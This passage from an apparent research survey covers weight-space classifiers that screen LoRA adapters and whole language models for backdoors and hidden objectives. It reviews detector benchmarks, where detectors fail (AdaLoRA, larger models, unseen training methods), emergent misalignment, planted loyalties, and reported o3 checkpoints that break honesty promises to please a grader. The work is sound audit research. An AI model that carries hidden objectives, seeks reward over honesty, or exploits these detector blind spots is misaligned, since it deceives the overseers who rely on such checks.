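Z-PEFT's overall AUC was 0.999 when its training set covered every attack and configuration in the test set. Pitzalis and colleagues found that concentration, kurtosis, entropy and the two rank measures influenced its decisions more than the size of the change did. The mix of influential features varied between attacks, so Z-PEFT does not seem to rely on a single pattern common to all backdoors.

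### What happens with unseen attacks

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one attack and tested it on another, using adapters that sort news stories by topic. Its AUC averaged 0.82 over the twelve possible pairs of attacks, ranging from 0.66 to 0.99. Z-PEFT averaged 0.87 in the same kind of test.

Training on several attacks helps detectors recognize a new one. The table gives the AUC when a detector trains on three attacks and is tested on a fourth. PEFTGuard has two columns because Pitzalis and colleagues limited its training to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data. In PEFTGuard's original tests, Sun and colleagues averaged the parameters of three classifiers and used contrastive learning, which trains a network to place examples of the same class close together.

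| Held-out trigger | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, original tests | Early spectral detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| Writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

Z-PEFT clearly outperformed PEFTGuard under the time limit and finished training in about half an hour. But PEFTGuard's original results are slightly higher on average than Z-PEFT's, so it isn't clear that spectral summaries generalize better than raw weights when computing time is plentiful. The two sets of tests may also have divided the adapters differently.

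A mean AUC of 0.943 on unseen attacks is impressive, but the attacks are fairly similar. All four use the same base model and news task, and the backdoor always produces the same answer, "World". PADBench also uses the same 250 clean adapters for all four attacks, so when a classifier is tested on an unseen attack, only the backdoored adapters are of a new kind.

Pitzalis and colleagues then made the test harder by mixing datasets, attacks, ranks and fine-tuning methods. They held out a group of adapters called Alpaca, in which a trigger word makes the model produce toxic replies. Z-PEFT's AUC on this group was 0.635, even though the training set contained a related attack that leads to toxic replies. The AUC had been 1.000 when the training set included other Alpaca adapters. More variety in training didn't reliably help. The AUC on the held-out sentence-structure attack was 0.878 with the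 mixed training set, compared with 0.910 when the training set contained only the three other news attacks.

In the tests by Pitzalis and colleagues, the early spectral detector did poorly even on attacks it had been trained on, scoring 0.45 on the rare-word attack and 0.41 on the sentence-structure attack. Its mean AUC of 0.468 therefore reflects more than a failure to generalize. The features that worked on Llama-3.2-3B evidently carried little information about these adapters, which were made for a different base model and mostly have a much higher rank. These results don't show how the latest version, with 20 features, would do. It uses all four attention projections, and most PADBench adapters change only two.

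### Scores below chance

The detectors failed most strikingly on AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each ΔW during training. When Pitzalis and colleagues held out all the AdaLoRA adapters from training, Z-PEFT's AUC on them was 0.263, so it gave a random clean adapter a higher suspicion score than a random backdoored one about 74% of the time. PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, did even worse. Its AUC on AdaLoRA was 0.000, which means it gave every clean adapter a higher suspicion score than every backdoored one.

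An AUC far below 0.5 shows that the weights contain information about the backdoor. Reversing PEFTGuard's ranking would have produced a perfect detector. But an auditor would need labeled AdaLoRA adapters to discover that the ranking was backwards, and it would be simpler to train a new classifier on those adapters. Both PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT separate AdaLoRA adapters perfectly when the training set includes them.

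To reverse the classifier's ordering of clean and backdoored AdaLoRA adapters, a backdoor has to push their features in the opposite direction from ordinary adapters, because a shift shared by all AdaLoRA adapters would leave the order unchanged. Suppose a backdoor lowers the stable rank of an ordinary adapter from 6 to 4, so the classifier learns to associate low values with backdoors. If AdaLoRA lowered every stable rank by 3, the clean adapters would have 3 and the backdoored ones 1. The classifier might flag them all, but it would still score the backdoored ones as more suspicious. The order would reverse if the backdoor instead raised the stable rank of an AdaLoRA adapter, for example from 2 to 3. Z-PEFT uses a linear classifier, so the same argument applies to its weighted sum of features.

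Both papers suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank is responsible. Another possible cause is that the AdaLoRA backdoors rarely worked. In PADBench, their trigger produced the intended response only 11% of the time, while the same attack succeeded more than half the time with the other fine-tuning methods on the same base model. Classifiers can still learn to recognize these adapters, which suggests that the classifiers respond to traces of the poisoned training data rather than to a working backdoor. TrojAI's evaluators found something similar when they tested detectors on networks whose triggers usually failed.

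Z-PEFT transferred very well to closer relatives of LoRA. When Pitzalis and colleagues held out each of four other fine-tuning methods in turn, its AUC on the held-out method was always at least 0.99.

### Choosing a threshold without knowing the answer

A detector that ranks adapters well can still be useless if nobody knows where to set the threshold. After training on the writing-style attack, PEFTGuard had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.85 on the other three attacks, but its accuracy on each was exactly 50%, probably because it gave every adapter the same label. Training on three attacks and combining classifiers largely solved this, with accuracies between 90% and 95% on the held-out attack.

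Z-PEFT's reported accuracies avoid the problem by using the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set. If there are 50, Pitzalis and colleagues flag the 50 adapters with the highest scores. They did this to measure how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from the rest, and they caution that the accuracies don't estimate real-world performance. Someone screening a public repository wouldn't know how many of its adapters were malicious, and an auditor with a single model would have no others to rank it against.

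*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives an example of a threshold that doesn't transfer between adapters of different ranks. One statistic, which measures how unevenly the changes are spread over an adapter's matrices, separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly at ranks 8, 16 and 32. But the threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. Setting a separate threshold for each rank fixes this because anyone can look up an adapter's rank, but the same fix wouldn't work for thresholds that vary by attack, since a defender can't look up which attack someone used.

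### Larger base models

Lelle's statistic worked perfectly on adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on adapters for a Qwen model with 7 billion. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried on the larger model scored above 0.70. The backdoors worked at least as well in the larger model, but their effect on the statistic shrank from about four times the normal variation between clean adapters to about a quarter of it. Most of the remaining variation came from the random seed, which determines such things as an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

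PEFTGuard's near-perfect results on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters show that size alone doesn't prevent a weight-space classifier from working. Sun and colleagues had hundreds of labeled adapters per setting and a classifier that could combine many small differences. Lelle had only four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones for the larger model, and looked at one statistic at a time. The tasks and triggers also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the argument about spare capacity made for small networks.

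The method seemed to work again on a third model in Lelle's tests, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Four statistics perfectly separated the model's clean adapters from its poisoned ones, although the statistic that had worked on the smaller Qwen model did not. But there were only three adapters of each kind, and an irrelevant statistic has a one in ten chance of perfectly separating that few by luck.

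### From an adapter to a whole model

Classifiers' success on adapters is good evidence that they can screen adapters for familiar attacks. It is much weaker evidence that they can screen a model in which training changed every weight, because the auditor loses most of the advantages that adapters offer.

The biggest loss in moving from adapters to frontier models is a small, clean ΔW, since an adapter contains only the results of one fine-tuning run. Lelle notes that even merging an adapter into the base model can make the change unrecoverable, and an auditor would then need an exact copy of the base model to subtract. The closest equivalent for a frontier model would be the difference between its weights before and after the later stages of training. That difference would contain everything the model learned in those stages, such as following instructions, writing code and refusing dangerous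 requests, and a planted loyalty might be a tiny part of it. If someone planted the loyalty earlier, both versions would contain it, and subtracting one from the other could remove the evidence of it.

Full fine-tuning also changes a model's weight matrices differently than LoRA does. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA often added strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, that were nearly perpendicular to all the original ones, while full fine-tuning made small adjustments to existing directions and added no intruders. Xie and Alanwar (2026) offer an explanation in *The Intruder Threshold*. A new direction stands out only if the update's largest singular value exceeds a threshold, which they calculate from the original matrix's singular values. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that its largest singular value stays far below the threshold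 in every layer they examined.

Neither of these works studied backdoors. A classifier with a reference model could still examine the spectrum of ΔW. Without one, it would have only the final weights, where a thinly spread change is hard to distinguish from the original matrix.

Some evidence suggests that these classifiers don't need the adapters to be low rank. PADBench includes adapters of rank 2,048, half the maximum for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Z-PEFT had an AUC of 0.96 on these adapters, though it hadn't trained on any of that rank, and PEFTGuard's accuracy on them was 96%. But on the small whole language models in TrojAI's round 9, Huster and colleagues' linear classifier had only moderate success, even with extra training examples. A classifier for fully fine-tuned models may still be possible, but it would probably need many labeled examples from the same base model.

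Reusing a classifier trained on adapters would be much riskier on fully fine-tuned models. AdaLoRA differs from LoRA far less than full fine-tuning does, yet that difference was enough to reverse the rankings. The hidden behavior would also be different, since every backdoor in these tests produces a fixed kind of response. Lamerton and Roger planted their narrow loyalties with rank-16 adapters, so researchers could test these detectors on more varied behavior without first getting them to work on whole models. A related experiment, classifying adapters by their training objective, is closer to what an auditor would need to detect.

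## Do learned objectives leave marks that a classifier can read?

A fixed-trigger backdoor is a shortcut through which the network recognizes a rare input, overrides its normal output, and produces the same result nearly every time. Ordinary training doesn't reward such a connection, so researchers expect it to stand out in the weights, for example as one unusually large singular value or a concentration of positive weights in the target class's row.

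A hidden objective might change a model's weights only slightly, with the changes spread out and much like those from ordinary training. Suppose someone trains a model to favor a certain company whenever it can do so unnoticed. The model already knows what the company sells, who its rivals are and how to write a persuasive comparison, so training may only have to change when it uses these abilities. The objective would affect many kinds of conversation, with different words each time, so the weights would not have to make any one output more likely. If the objective formed gradually over a long training run, its traces would also be mixed with those of everything else the model learned.

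The idea that learned objectives leave marks a classifier can read is only a hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed. Some broad changes in behavior depend on surprisingly few directions inside a model, and one small experiment classified adapters by training objective without error. But that experiment can't show that the classifier recognized the objectives. The best evidence about objectives that nobody planted comes from models' behavior rather than their weights.

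Reese and colleagues describe an experiment that tests one part of the hypothesis, the lack of a fixed connection between input and output. TrojAI's evaluators took 40 language models with planted triggers. For some triggers, the training examples put a set response immediately after the trigger, and for others the response could come anywhere later in the text. The evaluators then used linear probes to predict whether the trojan was active. These simple classifiers read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. At the best layer, the probes had an average AUC of 0.998 when the response came immediately and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The position of the response mattered more to the probes' performance than how reliably the trojan worked.

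This drop would be expected if a looser connection leaves a fainter internal signal, and the connection in a secret loyalty is looser still. However, the probes read activations on inputs that contained a known trigger, which is much easier than finding an unknown behavior in the weights. Part of the drop may also be due to chance, because the probes had to predict whether the response would appear within the next 50 tokens (short pieces of text), which is harder when it can appear anywhere.

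### Classifying adapters by objective

The most direct test is Paul (2026), *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Paul wrote down the hypotheses and success criteria, then made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters.

Most of the altered adapters were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt to teach a model to favor the one people preferred. Paul swapped the labels, so the model learned to favor the rejected response. One group of adapters used pairs about harmlessness and another used pairs about helpfulness, both from the same Anthropic dataset.

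| Group | Adapters | How Paul made them | Main difference within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses | Random seed |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | DPO with swapped labels | Training length, 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | DPO with swapped labels | Training length, 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Steering | 10 | Activation differences written into the adapter, with no training | Target (refusal or sycophancy) and strength |
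| Pilot adapters | 4 | DPO | Mixed |

Paul summarized each ΔW by its size, spectral features such as stable rank and entropy, and direction. The direction features came from comparing an adapter's strongest output directions (its leading left singular vectors) with those of an average healthy adapter. Paul then classified the adapters with a logistic regression.

The classifier separated healthy from altered adapters with an AUC of 1.00, and did the same for all six pairings of the healthy, inverted-harmlessness, inverted-helpfulness and refusal-steering groups. The hardest pairing was the two inverted groups, which shared every training setting and differed only in their data. The classifier relied most on direction, with coefficients about ten times as large as those for spectral shape and 30 times those for size.

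Paul also looked for the main axis of variation among the DPO adapters without using labels. That axis separated the two objectives perfectly and had almost no correlation with training length, which Paul had expected to have more influence.

These results are evidence that training can leave a readable pattern even without a trigger and a fixed response. In a pilot with seven adapters, the overall summary statistics drifted back toward normal with longer training. After 600 steps they were within 4% of the healthy average, although behavior differed most at that point, but features computed layer by layer still separated the adapters. The signal was spread evenly over the layers, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found stronger evidence of backdoors in late layers. This fits the idea that broad changes are less localized, but seven adapters are far too few to establish it.

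### Objective, dataset or training method?

All the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning, and none came from DPO. A classifier that only recognized DPO would therefore have separated healthy adapters from inverted ones perfectly, but it would also have flagged an adapter that DPO had made safer.

The comparison between the two inverted objectives avoids this problem, because Paul used DPO for both. But all of these adapters had the same random seed, and all the adapters for a given objective were trained on the same 200 examples. At eight examples per step, one pass through the data takes 25 steps, so the shortest runs made two passes and the longest made 80. The adapters for one objective are therefore more like snapshots of a single training run than like separately trained models. Paul divided them into training and test sets at random, so an adapter trained for 600 steps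 could be in the test set while adapters trained on the same examples for 300 and 1,000 steps were in the training set.

Because the models trained on each objective were near-copies, the experiment effectively had one example of each objective. The classifier may have recognized the inverted preferences, the topics of the prompts, or some incidental feature of the particular examples. The unlabeled analysis has the same problem, because any of these differences could separate the two clusters. The shared seed also made the task easier by removing a major source of the variation that hid backdoors in Lelle's larger model.

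The test groups contained only two to five adapters per class. With three adapters of one kind and two of the other, a random ranking would separate the two kinds perfectly one time in ten. Six perfect comparisons are unlikely to be luck, but even a larger test set made in the same way would not show what the classifier had recognized.

A better test would use several datasets and seeds for each objective, and would include DPO adapters trained on the same harmlessness pairs with the original labels. Spectral features might have trouble with those. For each pair of responses, DPO minimizes

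L = −log S(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the response labeled as preferred, y⁻ is the other one, p and p₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give them, β is a constant, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). At the start of training p equals p₀, so the expression in square brackets is zero and swapping the labels exactly reverses the gradient. With the same seed, the first step toward harm is the first step toward harmlessness with a minus sign.

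But ΔW and −ΔW have the same singular values. The matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) from the introduction has singular values of 3.16 and 0, and so does the matrix with rows (−2, −2) and (−1, −1). A detector that reads only singular values, such as Z-PEFT, could not distinguish the two steps. Paul's direction features might not help either, because the two matrices can share left singular vectors. Classifiers that read the raw weights don't have this problem. The symmetry also breaks down as training continues, but it is unclear how much of the problem would remain after hundreds of steps.

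Paul also trained a classifier on healthy and DPO adapters and tested it on the steering adapters, where its AUC was 0.00. This resembles PEFTGuard's failure on AdaLoRA, but it is weaker evidence. As Paul describes the result, every steering adapter looked less suspicious than every DPO adapter, but the steering adapters may still have looked more suspicious than healthy ones. They are also a poor stand-in for adapters with a hidden objective, because at every strength Paul tried, they made the model repeat tokens instead of writing sentences. An automatic safety classifier labeled nearly all of this output unsafe, while GPT-4o judged none of 300 responses harmful. Still, Z-PEFT's failures on unseen methods are a separate reason not to trust a classifier on kinds of training that it hasn't seen.

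### Does the score measure harm?

Paul gave the models 330 harmful requests and measured how often they complied. The average compliance rate was 11% for healthy adapters, 27% for inverted harmlessness and 15% for inverted helpfulness. Across these 24 adapters, the classifier's suspicion score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance.

Paul's correlation may not show that the score measures how harmful a model is. A score that separated healthy adapters from altered ones, but held no information about which altered ones were worse, could produce a correlation as high. The scores fell into two clumps, near 0.001 for healthy adapters and near 0.999 for DPO adapters. If ten adapters rank below fourteen others on both measures, and the order within each group is random, the expected rank correlation is 0.73.

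The inverted-helpfulness adapters also got very high suspicion scores, even though they were only slightly more compliant than healthy ones. Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the size of ΔW had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance, which is unsurprising because both grew with the number of training steps. The harmful objective also wasn't hidden, since a standard set of harmful requests exposed it.

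### Shared directions behind broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it recommend crimes or praise dictators in response to unrelated questions. Like a hidden objective, this emergent misalignment affects many topics and has no fixed output, so research on it helps show how a general change in behavior is represented inside a model. If such changes were always diffuse, models fine-tuned on different bad examples should have little in common internally.

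In several experiments, fine-tuning on different data left similar marks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on encouragement of extreme sports. Fine-tuning shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, versus 0.11 for matched random adapters.

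Nadaf also found relevant directions in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical responses twice, once as a reckless speaker's words and once as a cautious speaker's, and Nadaf derived the directions from the differences in its activations. Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced broadly misaligned answers from 28% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. The removal also eliminated the narrow bad behavior the fine-tune was meant to teach, so it may have taken away the model's ability to play any bad character.

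The fine-tune seems to have reused something the model could already represent, as a hidden objective might, which supports one part of the hypothesis. But the behavior depended on a few directions despite affecting many topics, which counts against another part. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports related evidence of reuse. In a synthetic test, misalignment spread more between subject areas on tasks the original model had learned well, possibly because the model used the same computations for those tasks in every area.

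The effect can also be concentrated in certain parts of a network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on the same three kinds of advice and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions, whereas unrelated rankings would share about 0.001 on average. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from 51% to 13% for finance, from 42% to 11% for sports and from 39% to 23% for medicine.

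This is promising for a detector like Z-PEFT, which examines each head separately. But Haseeb and Tahir ranked the heads by their activations, and harmless fine-tuning might work mainly through the same heads. In that case, changes to those heads would not distinguish a misaligned adapter from an ordinary one.

All three datasets consist of advice to a user, which may be why the models look alike. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that emergent misalignment converges on one direction, with similarities mostly above 0.8. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on 32-billion-parameter models, using data in other formats. They rewrote some of the advice as programming exercises and also used a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset can cause emergent misalignment too.

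| Datasets compared with bad medical advice | Model | Same format? | Average similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | Olmo | Yes | 0.77 |
| Unpopular tastes, as conversation | Qwen | Roughly | 0.80 |
| The same medical advice, as code | Qwen | No | 0.46 |
| Insecure code | Olmo | No | −0.04 |
| Unpopular tastes, as code | Qwen | No | −0.12 |

Bad medical advice had more in common with odd musical tastes in the same format than with the same advice written as code. The mismatch also affected behavior. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model increased them to 15.3%.

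Changing the format also reduced the misalignment the data caused by about half on average, so some of the directions may be harder to measure accurately. Even so, a classifier trained only on models that give bad advice might learn to recognize advice data. To avoid this, its training set would need the same kind of misbehavior in many formats, and harmless examples in each format.

### From activations to weights

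These shared directions are in activations and don't guarantee a shared pattern in the weights. Suppose a layer receives the input (1, 1) and fine-tuning has to add (1, 0) to its output. The weight change ΔW could have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), or rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Both have the same effect on this input, but they have no nonzero entries in common. Comparing them weight by weight would show no similarity, while comparing their output directions would show a match.

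In a real model, the effect of a weight change (ΔW) also passes through many later layers. In Paul's experiment, weights and activations each separated the two inverted objectives perfectly, but the directions involved were almost unrelated. The highest cosine similarity between a probe's direction and a strong output direction of ΔW was about 0.1.

Nadaf looked for the activation directions in the weights by translating them into weight changes in a simple way. The resulting component made up 0.3% of the total weight change, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment. Preventing training from changing the weights along those directions barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. An auditor who looked in the weights for a direction found in activations could easily miss the misalignment.

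Directions derived from the weights themselves were more useful. Nadaf took eight of them from the weight changes of the three misaligned models and found that a harmful fine-tune changed the weights along these directions far more than their number would predict. Blocking a new fine-tune from using them reduced its preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 on Nadaf's scale, while blocking random directions reduced it by 0.15. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the effect on preference was borderline by Nadaf's preferred statistical test (p = 0.052).

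This result is more relevant to a weight-space classifier than the failed translation is, because such a classifier also learns from the weights of labeled examples. The crucial question is whether harmless fine-tunes use the same directions.

### Adding and subtracting behaviors

In weight arithmetic, researchers treat a ΔW as something they can add to a model to give it a behavior, or subtract to take the behavior away. The same idea suggests a simple monitor. An auditor could train one model to behave badly and another to behave well, subtract the second model's weights from the first's to get a direction D, and measure how closely a new ΔW points along it:

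s = ⟨ΔW, D⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖D‖)

Here ⟨ΔW, D⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm of ΔW. Using s amounts to using a linear classifier built from a single pair of models. Unlike singular values, s changes sign when ΔW does, so it can distinguish a weight change that promotes a behavior from one that suppresses it.

If the bad behavior accounts for 1% of a ΔW's energy and the rest is perpendicular to D, then s is 0.1. That score is highly suspicious if harmless fine-tunes typically score within 0.02 of zero, but unremarkable if their scores vary by 0.2. The monitor therefore depends as much on a good sample of harmless fine-tunes as on a good D.

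It also depends on behaviors adding up in a predictable way, and they often don't. Nadaf added together four adapters, each trained on a different kind of bad data. Three of the four adapters individually moved the model further toward misaligned answers than the sum did. A single adapter trained on all four kinds of data also had a larger effect than the sum, scoring 128.2 against 115.6 on Nadaf's scale. The scale is a crude measure of misalignment, since an adapter trained on a harmless mixture scored 115.2. But the result suggests that an objective learned alongside other things may not look like the same objective learned alone.

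### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Hidden objectives may work less reliably than the backdoors in most tests, as Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty did. TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round accepted a backdoored model only if all its triggers worked more than 95% of the time.

Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators ran each team's best detector on 12 models that had missed this threshold. The four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test varied widely in their results on these less reliable backdoors, and the worst was close to chance.

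The experiment doesn't show that weaker behaviors leave weaker marks in the weights. The account of it doesn't name the four detectors or explain whether they read weights. They may have used trigger inversion, which was generally the more successful approach on TrojAI's larger models. Trigger inversion depends on the trigger working, so it could fail on an unreliable backdoor whatever the weights look like. With only 12 models, the scores are also very uncertain.

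The test on leftover question-answering models is better evidence because weight-based detectors had competed in that round. Most detectors did almost as well on these models as on the official ones, even though most of the leftover backdoors scored only between 0.1 and 0.4, below the official round's minimum of 0.75. But if the detectors were picking up traces of poisoned training, they might find nothing in a model that acquired its objective from ordinary data.

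### Objectives that nobody planted

Reward-seeking is probably the best-studied example of an objective that can arise without anyone planting it. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developers intended.

Reward seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in an unintended way. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding task by hardcoding the answers to the tests. If the model holds back because a grader would probably catch it, it is seeking reward without hacking. A classifier trained on models labeled by whether they cheat would misclassify this model.

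In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about what its grader rewards. The model is a reward-seeker to the extent that each copy then does what it believes the grader rewards.

They applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. When the documents made a late checkpoint believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time. The rate was 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while preferences between other authorities changed much less.

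The method fine-tunes the model to change its beliefs, but it measures reward-seeking from the model's behavior, not its weights. Someone with access to o3 could compare the weights of early and late checkpoints, but a classifier that told them apart might only be detecting longer training. Choosing labels would also be difficult, because Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that depends on the kind of task.

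Other researchers are studying why such traits spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It concerns how often a trait appears, not what the trait looks like in the weights. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training favors reward-seeking over behavior that earns a high reward without seeking it.

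A trait can even spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation where the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait positively correlated with quality still became more common, and a negatively correlated one became rarer.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, and a trait appears in four of the five good attempts and one of the five bad ones. If training counts each good attempt twice, the trait's share rises from 50% to 9/15, or 60%. Training did not single out the trait, so there may be no separate change in the model's weights for a classifier to find.

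Reinforcement learning may also mainly amplify traits that a model already has. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), two numbers help predict how common a behavior will become: how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. In each batch of training, the behavior gains log-weight of

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behavior, Ā is their average advantage in reward, and κη is a constant of the training setup. At the same advantage, a behavior in 10% of attempts gains ten times as much per batch as one in 1%. If the behavior exists before this stage, a comparison with the earlier model might reveal only what made it more frequent.

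Reinforcement learning can still produce concentrated changes. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a rank-1 part of the weight change, meaning a single direction per matrix, was enough to recover over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. If such a concentrated change can improve a skill as broad as reasoning, an objective might be concentrated too. But this also means useful training can normally produce a dominant singular value, so that value alone isn't a sign of tampering. A trait that spread along with the skill might even share its direction.

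Reward-seeking doesn't always appear, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a small project on a different model, so it doesn't cast much doubt on the o3 result. But it means that Olmo 3, whose weights anyone can inspect, is not a known example of a reward-seeking model. To train a classifier for reward-seeking, researchers would need many separate training runs, some that produced it and some that didn't.

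## Where would the labeled training examples come from?

A classifier for hidden objectives would need to be trained on many models known to have such objectives and many known to be free of them. For small networks, researchers train both kinds themselves. But nobody has certified any frontier model free of hidden objectives, and training enough new ones would cost tens of billions of dollars. The practical substitute is to fine-tune existing models into "model organisms", which are deliberately given hidden objectives. This is cheap, but a classifier trained on these models may learn to recognize how researchers plant objectives instead of the objectives themselves.

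### Why a clean label is hard to justify

Researchers can check a "bad" label by testing whether the model misbehaves. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three biases in models that answer medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They tested for each bias by asking the same questions with and without the relevant trait. A model that chooses a low dose for everyone has learned a different behavior, so its label would be wrong.

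There is no comparable check for a "clean" label, because a model that behaves well on any set of tests may still misbehave in situations they didn't cover. In TrojAI's image rounds, "clean" meant that the organizers controlled the training data and had not put a trigger in it. Even with that control, some labels were wrong. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* lists four training networks, out of about 500 labeled as poisoned, that contained no trigger because of a software bug.

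The label is less reliable for language models, since the people who build the test sets rarely control the original training. The training set for NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* has two models, both poisoned, and NIST refers contestants who want clean examples to Hugging Face. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviors in an open language model for *AuditBench* and caution that they did not remove its existing quirks. An auditor could therefore find a real problem that nobody planted.

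Wrongly labeling models as clean can spoil both the training and the testing of a classifier. If all the training examples descend from one base model that already contains a planted loyalty, traces of that loyalty are in both the clean and the bad examples, so the classifier learns to ignore them. In testing, if a detector flags three of 300 supposedly clean models and those three do have hidden objectives, the flags are correct, but the researchers would record a false positive rate of 1%.

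### How many clean models does a test need?

Suppose a detector's true false positive rate is p, and researchers run it on n clean models chosen independently. The probability that it raises no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be no higher than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For a claimed false positive rate below 1%, it gives 300 models, and the exact answer is 299. The detector must not flag any of them. If it flags one, the researchers need 473 models to support the same claim, and if it flags two, they need 628.

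These models are in addition to the training set, which for small networks was about 50 models per architecture. A chart of estimates up to July 2026 in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars. At a round $300 million each, 50 such runs would cost $15 billion and 300 would cost $90 billion. The estimates cover hardware and energy for the run itself. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that this cost had grown by a factor of about 2.4 per year since 2016, so a collection of frontier models would also go out of date quickly.

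Waiting for companies to produce enough models wouldn't solve the problem either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, extrapolated that about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would exist by the start of 2027, and over 200, but still fewer than 300, by the start of 2030. Those models would also have many different architectures, and the older ones would no longer be at the frontier.

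Fine-tuning many copies of one model is vastly cheaper. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of their adapters on 6,000 conversations each, using a base model with 70 billion parameters. If a conversation has 2,000 tokens, that is 12 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × 70 billion × 12 million ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ operations

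Training three hundred adapters would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than one sixty-thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation training run. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to write the conversations and run any later training stages, but computing power is clearly not the main obstacle.

The catch is that 300 adapters for one base model are 300 examples of fine-tuning and only one example of pretraining. They could show how often a detector wrongly flags fine-tuned versions of that model, which may be all a company needs if it trusts the base. They say much less about other base models. When results within a group are correlated, n of them are worth roughly

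n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two. If false alarms on copies of the same base model had a correlation of only 0.1, then 300 copies would be about as informative as ten independently trained models.

### Shrinking populations in TrojAI

TrojAI's datasets show how quickly labeled examples become scarce as models grow. The table gives the counts Reese and colleagues list for some of TrojAI's detection rounds.

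| Round | Type of model | Training models | Test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 1,000 | 100 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 288 | 216 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 120 | 240 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 |
| October 2024 | Large language models | 11 | 136 |

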